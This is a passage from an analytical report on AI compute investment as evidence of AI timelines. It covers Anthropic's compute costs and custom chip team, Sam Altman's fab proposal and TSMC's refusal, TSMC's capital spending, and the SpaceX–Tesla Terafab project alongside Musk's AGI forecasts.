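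Anthropic then seems to have been short of computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that buying short-term compute turned a second-quarter profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. Amodei had told Patel that AI companies lose money when they overestimate demand. The third quarter suggests that they can also lose money by ordering too little in advance and then buying more in a hurry.

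The $567 million operating loss was small compared with what the caution was meant to prevent. It was about 3 percent of the quarter's revenue, though it doesn't include any sales Anthropic missed for lack of computing. One year of fast growth also can't show that a larger order would have been wise. Amodei had to decide before he knew the outcome, and the second year of tenfold growth would require adding another $900 billion in yearly revenue.

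Anthropic isn't cautious by ordinary standards. In December 2025 Amodei said that it planned around a low-growth case, which he thought actual growth had about a 90 percent chance of exceeding. Yet it must pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

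Patel told Amodei that his spending seemed compatible with the view that trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. Amodei rejected that view, and his explanation is sound but limited. Patel had still identified a real problem with inferring a company's expectations from its purchases, since a cautious company that expects powerful AI in 2027 could order as much computing as a bolder one that expects it in 2036.

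### From exploration to a chip team

In April 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* reported that Anthropic was considering building its own chip because AI chips were scarce. The company had no dedicated team or specific design, and might still decide only to buy chips.

Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that by early July Anthropic was talking to Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip. The talks were at an early stage, and Anthropic had not decided what work the chip would do or how fast it should be. The company told reporters that chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia remained central to its plans. But The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly explores custom chip manufacturing with Samsung* noted that Anthropic had already hired Clive Chan, an early member of the chip teams at Tesla and OpenAI.

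Anthropic confirmed its custom chip project on August 5. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) describes a plan to design the chip alongside future Claude models, so that its memory and other features suit them. Anthropic also advertised for engineers to build simulations in which Claude could learn to test chip designs. In The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*, the company calls custom chips the latest step in its strategy of using many kinds of chips.

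In November The Information reported that a 15-person team was using Claude for engineering and design. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reports that the engineers think Claude could make the work faster than at Nvidia or AMD, but that they compared estimates, not measured times. In August SiliconANGLE wrote that the chip would probably be for inference, whereas 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) says it is for both training and running Claude. Anthropic has not disclosed when production will begin, and its talks with Samsung have not led to any announced order.

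If Anthropic had started designing in August 2026 and followed the schedule of OpenAI's Jalapeño, it would install its first racks around June 2028 and reach large volumes in the spring of 2029. Both dates fall after Amodei's central forecast for powerful AI. Anthropic might still want the chip because it expects to need computing power after powerful AI arrives, or because Amodei could be wrong about the date. It might also think the project is cheap enough to start even if neither reason turns out to matter.

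### Longer horizon or larger bill

Anthropic's growth alone is enough to explain why it started designing a chip. A summary of the Reuters report on daily.dev puts the development cost at about $500 million. Suppose Anthropic moves a tenth of its computing to its own chip and saves 20 percent on that part. The time needed to recover the $500 million then depends on how much it spends on computing:

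| Yearly spending on computing | Yearly saving | Time to recover $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $40 million | 12.5 years |
| $10 billion | $200 million | 2.5 years |
| $39 billion (rate in the third quarter of 2026) | $789 million | 7.6 months |
| $70 billion | $1.4 billion | 4.3 months |

When Anthropic's revenue was about $1 billion a year, its spending on computing was probably nearer the top row, and designing a chip would have been a poor investment whatever the company thought about powerful AI. By the third quarter of 2026, the same chip would have paid for itself within a year of deployment. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to reconsider designing one even if its forecast for powerful AI had not changed.

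The timing fits this explanation. When Reuters reported Anthropic's first exploration of chip design, the company's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion in late 2025, and Amodei had repeated his early dates only two months before. Anthropic may have privately come to expect a longer wait even as its revenue grew faster than planned and its models improved quickly, but the shortage of chips and the size of the bill better explain its interest in designing a chip.

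Better software also makes it easier to adopt a new chip. Anthropic reported in November that Claude had prepared one model to process prompts on AMD's MI355X in about three days, work that could previously take up to 12 months (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Anthropic's own chip would need the same kind of software. But if Anthropic can switch easily among other companies' chips, it can bargain harder with their makers, which makes its own chip less necessary.

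The team has cost little so far. If each of the 15 people costs $2 million a year, a generous guess, the total is $30 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing every seven hours in the third quarter. It could cancel the project before ordering any wafers and lose almost nothing, but it could cancel its contract with Amazon only if Amazon broke it.

Those contracts also limit how much the chip can save. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments averaging about $34 billion a year into 2033. Its own chips can't reduce those payments and can only supply computing it needs beyond what they cover. The chip is worth making only if Anthropic keeps growing for several years after the date when Amodei expects powerful AI.

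## Sam Altman's factory proposals and TSMC's response

Every sponsor discussed so far gets its chips from fabs that others paid for. In 2023 and early 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to get dozens of new fabs built for AI with money from investors, governments and chipmakers. He never raised the money, and TSMC turned him down. TSMC has since increased its own spending on fabs to a record, which is better evidence of what a company expects than Altman's proposal was.

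### Five to seven trillion dollars

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's capacity to make chips. One person familiar with the talks said the project could require as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion (OODA Loop, 2024). The semiconductor industry sold $526 billion of chips in 2023, according to the Marketing AI Institute, so $7 trillion was about 13 years of world sales at that rate.

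Altman intended existing chipmakers, not OpenAI, to build and operate the fabs, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman Is Raising Trillions to Boost the World’s Chip-Building Capacity*. HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others* describes a partnership in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies would jointly fund the project. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* reports that the fabs would serve other customers as well as OpenAI. It remained unclear who would own them.

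The commonly cited figure of 36 fabs comes from a New York Times account based on nine unnamed people. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’* repeats that account and assigns the whole $7 trillion to those 36 plants. That would be $194 billion each, about eight times the $25 billion TSMC now expects to pay for an advanced fab in Arizona. At TSMC's price, 36 fabs would cost $900 billion. So if both reported numbers are right, most of the money was for something else, probably power stations and data centers. Altman's post from that week, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*, fits this reading. He wrote that the world needed more "fab capacity, energy, datacenters, etc" than people were planning to build.

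Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that he had never said OpenAI was raising $7 trillion. He was not denying the talks, and he didn't offer a smaller number.

The investor Sam Lessin called the sum "showmanship," Fortune (2024) reported. Asked how many GPUs $7 trillion would buy, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked, "Apparently all the GPUs," and then argued that computers would keep improving and so bring the cost down, according to Quartz. Huang sells the chips that Altman found too scarce, but he was right that a plan priced at today's performance overstates the hardware needed for a given amount of work. Total spending may not be lower, though, because cheaper computing has so far led AI companies to buy more of it.

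### TSMC says no

In June 2024, on the day he also became chairman, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe," according to Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* gives the business reason, which is that TSMC needs to keep a fab at least 80 percent busy and did not project enough demand to do that with so many new fabs.

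This objection would have applied even if outside investors had paid for the 36 fabs. If demand had fallen short, the half-empty plants would have competed for orders with TSMC's existing fabs, and wafer prices would have dropped for all of them. TSMC would also have needed thousands of experienced engineers to start so many plants at once.

OpenAI turned to its chip project with Broadcom and now pays manufacturers to make its chips instead of funding factories. TSMC makes its processors, and Samsung may make later ones, according to *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* (Tom's Hardware). This route is far cheaper to start, since even a generous estimate of $1 billion to develop a chip is 4 percent of the price of one fab.

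OpenAI is not known to have revived the idea of funding fabs. In September 2025, Altman wrote that he wanted to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, but he was describing everything from chips and power to buildings and robots.

The original proposal is poor evidence of when Altman expected transformative AI. He was mostly asking for other people's money, so he had little to lose if the plan failed, and he may have opened the negotiation by asking for more than he expected to get. The proposal was also consistent with his stated dates. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days." Two to three thousand days would put it between early 2030 and late 2032, by which time fabs started in 2024 would have been open for a year or more, so he could have wanted the fabs because he believed those dates. The proposal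 does show that he thought the world would need much more computing than TSMC was preparing to supply.

### Why a fab is a longer bet than a chip

An advanced fab costs $20 billion to $30 billion. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes a plan to spend $100 billion on four more fabs for 2nm or newer processes, or $25 billion each. Stan (2026) says in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* that each fab at a possible Texas campus would cost $20 billion or more.

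Construction time depends heavily on location. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years later. According to the transcript published by 华尔街见闻, TSMC announced an extra 3nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in October 2026 and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Tainan already has TSMC's suppliers, engineers and older fabs nearby.

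A finished fab takes time to earn its full income because its engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, and bring more machines into use. TSMC began making 2nm chips in volume at the end of 2025 and was happy with the yield. In the third quarter of 2026, the process still brought in only 8 percent of wafer revenue, and its high starting costs were the main reason TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points.

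A fab's machines last much longer than any chip design. TSMC's 7nm process entered volume production in 2018 and still supplied 10 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC is also converting some 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips. If a new design makes today's AI chips obsolete, fab owners are therefore better protected than accelerator owners, because somebody still has to manufacture the new design, perhaps on the same machines. Fabs also don't depend on AI alone, since phones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

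What a fab cannot easily survive is standing half empty, because most of its costs continue whether or not it has orders. An example with TSMC's figures shows how much this matters. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The fab costs $25 billion and takes three years to build, between the Tainan and Arizona times.
2. When full, it brings in revenue of $12.5 billion a year, half its cost. This is cautious. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, an extra $54 billion a year, after capital spending of $40 billion to $42 billion in 2025 (VectorShift gives the earlier figures). Some of that growth came from using older fabs more fully.
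3. TSMC keeps 62 percent of revenue as cash before capital spending, as it did that quarter. A full fab therefore yields $7.75 billion a year and costs $4.75 billion to run.
4. The running costs stay the same when the fab is partly empty. This exaggerates a little, since an idle line uses fewer materials and an owner with lower profits pays less tax.

| Share of capacity in use | Cash per year | Payback after opening | Payback from groundbreaking |
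|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $7.75 billion | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 80 percent | $5.25 billion | 4.8 years | 7.8 years |
| 60 percent | $2.75 billion | 9.1 years | 12.1 years |

If use falls by 40 percent, the payback period after opening nearly triples. With a discount rate of 10 percent, ten years of production, and money spent on average 18 months before opening, the fab breaks even at about 75 percent of capacity, close to TSMC's reported minimum of 80 percent. TSMC's recent growth suggests that yearly revenue could equal the full cost of the fab, in which case a fab running at full capacity would pay for itself 1.6 years after opening.

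On the same figures, if transformative AI made the fab worthless (k = 0), a company sure of filling it until then would need a median date for transformative AI about seven years away to justify building it. The equivalent for Amazon's Trainium3 is 5.8 years. If the fab kept half its earning power, the date would need to be only about 1.8 years away. Building a fab is therefore the industry's strongest evidence of a long horizon, but only if the owner expects k to be low.

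### How much TSMC is building

TSMC makes this long-term bet for nearly everyone else. Its AI accelerator revenue forecast and its capital spending have risen together.

| Date | Forecast growth in AI accelerator revenue, 2024–2029 | Capital spending plan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mid-40s percent a year, already running slightly ahead | $40–42 billion for 2025 |
| January 2026 | Mid-to-high 50s percent a year | $52–56 billion for 2026 |
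| July 2026 | Above the January forecast, with no new number | $60–64 billion for 2026 |

The January forecast is in MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and the July spending plan is in Zhitong Finance's *TSM.US (TSM.US) FY26Q2 conference call*. The difference between the first two forecasts compounds over five years, with growth of 45 percent a year multiplying revenue by 6.4 and growth of 57 percent multiplying it by 9.5. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for total revenue growth that year to 44 percent but kept its spending plan unchanged. TSMC expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Analysts' average estimate of its 2027 spending is $75 billion.

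郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction. It plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. These figures include chip-packaging plants as well as fabs. Altman had suggested about twice that number, which TSMC found unbelievable.

TSMC's planned US investment totals are larger but less firm. In July 2026 the company raised its plan from $165 billion to $265 billion, for 12 fabs and packaging plants. On December 4, at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, Wei announced another $100 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the formal statements from TSMC and the US government still list $265 billion. Wei made the announcement beside President Trump, whose government had negotiated a trade deal with Taiwan that January, so politics may explain the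 total as well as demand does.

TSMC can also slow down. Even the $100 billion from July has no fixed schedule, and its timing depends on the market and customers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Washinmura's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Addresses US Fab Progress, Competition, and More* (2026) reports that Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC had enough land in Arizona for the next ten years. Holding land cheaply preserves the option to build. A company can also put up the building and wait to install the machines, which are most of the cost. So the yearly budget of $60 billion to $64 billion is better evidence of what TSMC expects than a total with no end date.

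### Checking the customers' demand

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked Wei whether the demand for AI was real. Wei answered that he was "very nervous" about it too, because investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent the previous months questioning the cloud companies that use the chips, and was persuaded that AI was helping their businesses and that they could afford to pay.

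TSMC has reason not to rely on orders, because when chips are scarce, customers may ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough, and those extra orders disappear once supply improves. Chen (2026), in *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*, reports Wei as saying that TSMC therefore also plans capacity with its customers' customers. For an accelerator, the direct customer might be Nvidia or Broadcom, and the customer's customer might be a company like Microsoft or OpenAI.

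By October 2026 TSMC was also sending its own staff to check construction progress at American data centers and whether they would have electricity. Wei said the reports were good. In June only about half of the US data centers due to open in 2026 had started construction, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). Customers without data centers to house their chips will order fewer the following year. Yet in January Wei had told analysts that the main bottleneck was TSMC's own wafers, not power. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarizes his answer, in which he said the big cloud companies had started planning for power five or six years earlier.

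Customers sometimes share the risk in advance, as they did during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, when some paid TSMC to reserve capacity. TSMC does not publish its current contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the new capacity customers have paid for or promised to fill. In the example above, a fab running at 60 percent of capacity yields $2.75 billion a year. If customers had guaranteed to pay for 80 percent of its capacity regardless of how much they used, it would yield $5.25 billion. With such a guarantee, TSMC's decision to build would also be weaker evidence of its own beliefs about demand.

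TSMC can bear the financial risk better than its customers can. In the third quarter of 2026, it generated NT$920 billion in cash from operations and put NT$443 billion, or 48 percent of that, into capital spending. Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow. TSMC also held about $126 billion in cash and securities. S&P Global (2026) found that investors were still worried and that TSMC's shares fell in July after it raised its spending plan.

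### Whether TSMC doubts the AI companies

A fab that TSMC begins in December 2026, builds in three years and runs at 80 percent of capacity would recover its cost in the autumn of 2034. TSMC must therefore expect strong demand for advanced chips well into the 2030s. It also plans to adopt the next generation of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, in 2030. Demand could be that strong whether AGI arrived in 2028 or in 2045. The spending would be hard to explain only if TSMC believed that transformative AI would come soon and make chips nearly worthless. In his prepared remarks in October, Wei justified the expansion by citing AI agents, customers' product plans and the spread of open models, and gave no date for AGI.

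TSMC's critics see its caution as evidence against the AI companies' forecasts. They argue that TSMC has the best information about chip demand and has heard the forecasts in private, and that it would build much faster if it believed them.

TSMC is planning for much slower growth than Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects, which gives this complaint some force. Amodei expects the computing capacity the industry adds each year to roughly triple annually, which would multiply it by about 27 between 2026 and 2029. At the growth rate TSMC forecast in January, its revenue from AI accelerators would only be about four times as high in 2029 as in 2026. Chips will do more work per dollar, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Amodei measures capacity in gigawatts. For both forecasts to hold, TSMC's revenue per gigawatt would have to fall by about 86 percent.

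But if TSMC's wafers are the bottleneck, its forecast for AI revenue partly reflects how much it can make. TSMC says equipment is in short supply, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the makers of the most specialized machines to limit the whole industry's output for about three years. Wei said in October that customers were still raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would grow or shrink.

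TSMC also has less to gain from a boom than its customers do. Almost all of the AI revenue that Dwarkesh Patel expects a fab to make possible would go to the companies that design, own and rent out the chips. If the boom fails, TSMC is left with an empty fab. In the example above, after discounting, a fab that is always full is worth $17 billion more than it cost, and one that runs at 60 percent loses $10 billion. TSMC should build it if the chance of filling it is above 37 percent. But thirty-six such fabs would all be full or all be partly empty, and in the bad case they would lose about $360 billion, almost three times TSMC's present cash and securities. Even a chief executive who thought Altman was probably right might therefore have refused. Amodei limits Anthropic's orders for much the same reason, and nobody takes that as proof that he doesn't believe his own forecast.

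TSMC seems to have underestimated demand in 2024, and it has raised its forecast repeatedly since it turned Altman down. At Dwarkesh Patel's price of $6 billion per gigawatt of yearly output, Altman's 36 fabs would supply about 150 gigawatts a year, half of what Amodei thinks the industry could be adding in 2029. In October 2026, TSMC confirmed that it was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, the factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan, on the condition that TSMC runs the fab itself (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*). Altman had proposed a similar division of labor, in which outsiders would pay and an established foundry would run the fabs.

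This history suggests that TSMC doubted how fast customers would buy and install chips, and changed its mind as they did so. It is much weaker evidence of what Wei thinks AI will be able to do by 2028, since he could doubt the pace of data center construction without doubting AI. The evidence will be clearer once equipment makers catch up with demand. If TSMC still spends only about half of its operating cash on new capacity then, while customers press for more, the complaint that it doesn't believe them will be much harder to dismiss.

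## The Terafab project of SpaceX and Tesla

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both want enormous new chip factories for AI, but Musk plans to have his own companies build and run them. The main sponsors of his project, which he calls Terafab, are the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Musk is chief executive of both. SpaceX is also an AI developer, because it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Terafab is therefore the closest thing to a chip factory funded by an AI developer.

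Musk both gives the early dates for AGI and controls the spending, whereas at Google those roles are separate. He has enough votes to decide any matter that goes to SpaceX's shareholders.

### What Musk plans to build

Musk presented Terafab in March 2026 at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, with a goal of producing one terawatt of AI compute a year (The Next Web, 2026). A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, more than three times what Dario Amodei thinks the whole industry could be adding in 2029. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that factories cost $6 billion for each gigawatt of yearly output, so factories on that scale would cost $6 trillion, about what Altman reportedly wanted to raise. The highest cost SpaceX has given a government body is $119 billion. At Patel's estimate, that would pay for about 20 gigawatts a year, or 2 percent of the goal, so the terawatt is better understood as an ambition than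 as the capacity of a planned factory.

Terafab would make both logic chips (processors) and memory chips, then package and test them on the same site. Few companies make both kinds, because each needs its own machines and skills. Musk has a reason to want both, since he considers memory the current bottleneck for AI hardware. The chips would go into Tesla's Optimus robots, its Cybercab driverless taxis and data centers in orbit, according to *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026).

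Intel joined the project in April. Musk plans to use 14A, Intel's next manufacturing process, which he described as "not yet totally complete." According to TrendForce, Intel expects it to be ready for production in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says his TeraFab facilities will use Intel's 14A process technology* reports that Tesla will run a pilot line and SpaceX will manufacture in volume. Neither company has run a leading-edge fab. A license would give them Intel's process, but they would also need engineers who can make working chips with it. In June Tesla hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel, as the project's first named director.

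### From $20 billion to $119 billion and back to $16.8 billion

Musk and his companies have given very different dollar figures for Terafab within a few months. The table combines the history in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) with reports from Semafor for April (*Musk pressures chipmakers to speed up $25B factory*, 2026) and San Angelo LIVE! for August (*Gov. Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion in Grimes County*, 2026).

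| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | About $20 billion | A fab near Austin | Announcement |
| April | $25 billion | A fab in Texas | Press reports |
| May | $55 billion, rising to $119 billion | Initial phases, then all phases, in Grimes County | Application to the county |
| June | $5 billion by the end of 2030 | Minimum investment in Grimes County | Signed agreement |
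| August | More than $16.8 billion | First phase in Grimes County | Announcement |

These sums differ in scope, so the sixfold rise and later steep fall don't track the cost of a single factory. The plan moved from Austin to a far larger campus in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, which may also include gas power plants and AI facilities. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) describes a two-site plan, with Austin as the other site. The August figure covers only the first phase.

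At $16.8 billion, the first phase is also modest for a chip factory, costing about two thirds as much as one of TSMC's new Arizona fabs. If the money also has to pay for memory production, packaging and power, the first phase will probably make fewer processors than a single TSMC fab. Yet Musk plans more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and says the factory will be the largest building on Earth.

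### What SpaceX has signed

capefearadvisors, an investment newsletter, gives the fullest account of the project's terms, quoting SpaceX's final prospectus, its agreements with Grimes County and eight applications for state tax relief. The newsletter is skeptical that SpaceX has the money to finish the factory, so its interpretations deserve more caution than its quotations.

In the prospectus, SpaceX calls its arrangement with Tesla a "general framework." The companies still have to agree on dates, milestones and who pays for what. SpaceX also warns investors that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project." By early July, Tesla had not used the word Terafab in any filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Intel had mentioned the project in one line of an earnings release.

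The county agreement is firmer. SpaceX must invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, but a safe-harbor clause excuses a small shortfall, so the real minimum is $4.5 billion. That is 27 percent of the first phase and less than 4 percent of the full $119 billion. SpaceX must also create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035, though employees who transfer from Musk's other companies count. It pays $20 million a year for 2027 through 2036 instead of ordinary county taxes. It also owed $10 million by August 2, 2026, regardless of what it built.

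SpaceX can leave the agreement at any time, for any reason, with 30 days' notice. It would then have to repay up to three years of the taxes the county has waived, minus what it has already paid in their place. In July 2026 there was nothing on the site to tax, so leaving would have cost only the $10 million, by the newsletter's reading. Early press reports put the maximum at $60 million, or three annual payments of $20 million. The difference hardly matters for judging SpaceX's commitment, since even $60 million is less than 0.4 percent of the first phase's cost. The $5 billion is only a condition for keeping a tax break that SpaceX can give up.

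The penalty rises as the factory grows. Suppose the county would otherwise tax property at 0.5 percent a year:

| Taxable property | Yearly tax waived | After subtracting $20 million | Repayment for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| $10.7 billion | $53.5 million | $33.5 million | $100 million |
| $45 billion | $225 million | $205 million | $615 million |

Even for the largest factory in the table, leaving would cost 1.4 percent of the property's value. By then, SpaceX would have a much better reason to stay, because it would lose most of what it had spent on buildings and recover only part of the price of its machines. The money SpaceX has already spent and couldn't get back is therefore the exit cost that matters for inferring Musk's expectations.

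The state applications cover four phases in two school districts and ask for about $1.66 billion of relief from school taxes through 2046. The eight applications commit SpaceX to ten jobs each, or 80 in all, whereas the governor announced 3,000. SpaceX has good reason to apply for every phase it might conceivably build, because the relief is large and it gives up very little in return. capefearadvisors treated the speed of signing as a test of whether SpaceX was serious. SpaceX seems to have passed, since *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court* (Graves, 2026) reported in early August that the state agreements were active.

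### A factory for the 2030s

The applications include a year-by-year schedule of how much taxable property SpaceX expects to have on the site. capefearadvisors added up the eight schedules:

| Year | Expected taxable property |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 million |
| 2027 | $176 million |
| 2028 | $4.2 billion |
| 2029 | $10.7 billion, the peak for phase 1 |
| 2032 | $21.8 billion in phase 2 alone, its peak |
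| 2035 | $21.8 billion in phase 3 alone, its peak |
| 2037 | $17.3 billion in phase 4 alone, its peak |

The site's total value peaks at about $45 billion in 2036, which is less than the sum of the four phases' peaks because the equipment in the early phases loses value while SpaceX builds the later ones.

Taxable value is only a rough guide to spending. If SpaceX spent $10 billion on machines in each of three years, and appraisers reduced the value of older machines by 15 percent a year, the machines would be worth $25.7 billion at the end, although SpaceX had spent $30 billion. The difference would grow with every further year of spending. Chipmakers also order lithography machines years in advance and may have to pay deposits, so a company could spend billions of dollars before any machine reached the site. Wages, design work and license fees never appear as taxable property. The schedule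 is a forecast that SpaceX prepared to obtain tax relief, so it may be more optimistic than the company's private plans.

Even with these limits, the schedule shows that SpaceX does not expect a working factory of any size before about 2029. The schedule also conflicts with the more optimistic forecasts for SpaceX's business. Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter of SpaceX's share offering, expects about $322 billion of AI revenue in 2030, according to capefearadvisors. To earn that with its own chips, SpaceX would need them in about 2029, when only the first phase of the factory would be built, so it would have to earn most of that revenue with other companies' chips.

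### The project at the end of 2026

Musk's companies had still not settled who would run all of Terafab. In early October, Musk rejected rumors that TSMC would take over the project and suggested a "sublease" of a cleanroom, a dust-free hall for making chips (Shilov 2026, in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), TSMC would not license its technology in return, but might help Musk's team build and maintain the factory and rent capacity there. TSMC insists on running any fab it uses, and Musk wants to control Terafab. Both conditions could be met if TSMC ran only the part it rented.

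Intel reaffirmed the 14A deal in the same week, but neither Intel nor SpaceX is known to have published a signed license, so outsiders still can't tell what Intel has to provide or what SpaceX would owe if it left the deal. A definitive agreement with Intel would be much better evidence that SpaceX intends to build than the county agreement is.

Reports disagree about when construction began. EconoTimes gives April 2026 for the Austin site. For Grimes County, KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) announced a groundbreaking in August, while Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) reported in December that SpaceX had filed permits and that its construction window was opening. The August event may have been ceremonial or limited to clearing land. Major construction seems to be just beginning,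 which matches the filed schedule.

SpaceX has not published what it spends on Terafab. Its total capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, more than its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026). At that rate, SpaceX takes four and a half hours to spend $40 million, the value of all the property it expected at the site in 2026. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Terafab has begun ordering machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. If those orders required large deposits, SpaceX may have committed far more than the schedule suggests.

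Tesla's role may also change soon. In October Musk called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a "good idea," and the two boards set up a special committee to study it (Wheatley 2026, in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*). They have not agreed on terms. A merger would make the framework between the two companies an internal matter and leave Intel as the main partner that could withdraw.

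### Musk's dates for AGI

Musk has given dates for human-level AI for years, in interviews, in posts and on SpaceX's August 2026 earnings call (SpaceX 2026).

| When he said it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, to the New York Times | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Missed |
| May 2022, on Twitter | AGI by 2029 | Still open |
| April 2024, to the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Missed |
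| January 2026, in Davos | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Still open |
| August 2026, to SpaceX investors | AI able to do perhaps anything digital by the end of 2027 | Still open |

It can be difficult to judge whether AI is smarter than a person, but Musk's own later statements show that he missed the two forecasts. In January 2026, six months after the deadline of his 2020 forecast, he still expected AI smarter than any human to come in the future. In August, four months after the two-year deadline he gave in 2024, he was still waiting for AI that could do any digital task. In both April 2024 and January 2026 he thought the milestone was at most about two years away, so by his estimates it had come no closer in 21 months. He has been more consistent about 2029, and progress since 2022 has made that forecast look reasonable.

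Musk's record suggests a crude correction to his latest forecast. The two years he allowed in April 2024 will have become about 3.7 if the latest date he gave in January 2026, the end of 2027, proves right. Stretching his August forecast by the same factor moves it from the end of 2027 to early 2029, when SpaceX expects to be installing much of Terafab's first phase. If Musk privately makes that correction, he could expect Terafab's first machines and human-level AI at about the same time. On his stated date, AI could do nearly everything digital when the site had $176 million of taxable property, or 0.4 percent of its expected maximum. On either date, almost all of the factory would be built afterwards.

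### What Dojo suggests about persistence

Tesla has already tried once to make its own AI hardware. In 2021 it presented Dojo, a computer built with Tesla-designed chips to train its driving software. Musk later described Dojo as a long shot worth taking because of the possible payoff. In August 2025 he shut it down and called the next version "an evolutionary dead end." He wanted Tesla's engineers to concentrate on a line of chips that could serve both cars and data centers. Five months later, when the design of one of those chips was in good shape, he said Tesla would resume work on a third generation of Dojo, and linked it to computing in space.

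Musk gave up the design quickly but soon returned to the goal. If he does the same at Terafab, he will keep trying to control his chip supply but change the site, the process or the partner. The move from Austin to Grimes County and the talks with TSMC fit that pattern. But a factory is harder to restart than a chip design. Engineers can return to old plans after five months, but an unfinished fab needs upkeep, and suppliers may give its place in the queue for machines to another customer.

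Changes like these would make the later phases unlikely to happen as planned. If Musk has a one in four chance each year of abandoning or reshaping the plan, the rate used above for chip roadmaps, phase 1 has a 42 percent chance of reaching its 2029 peak as planned, phase 2 has an 18 percent chance of reaching its own peak, phase 3 has 8 percent and phase 4 has 4 percent. Weighted by these chances, the four peaks total about $11 billion instead of $72 billion. The rate could be lower for a factory than for a chip, because SpaceX would lose more by stopping once construction was well under way.

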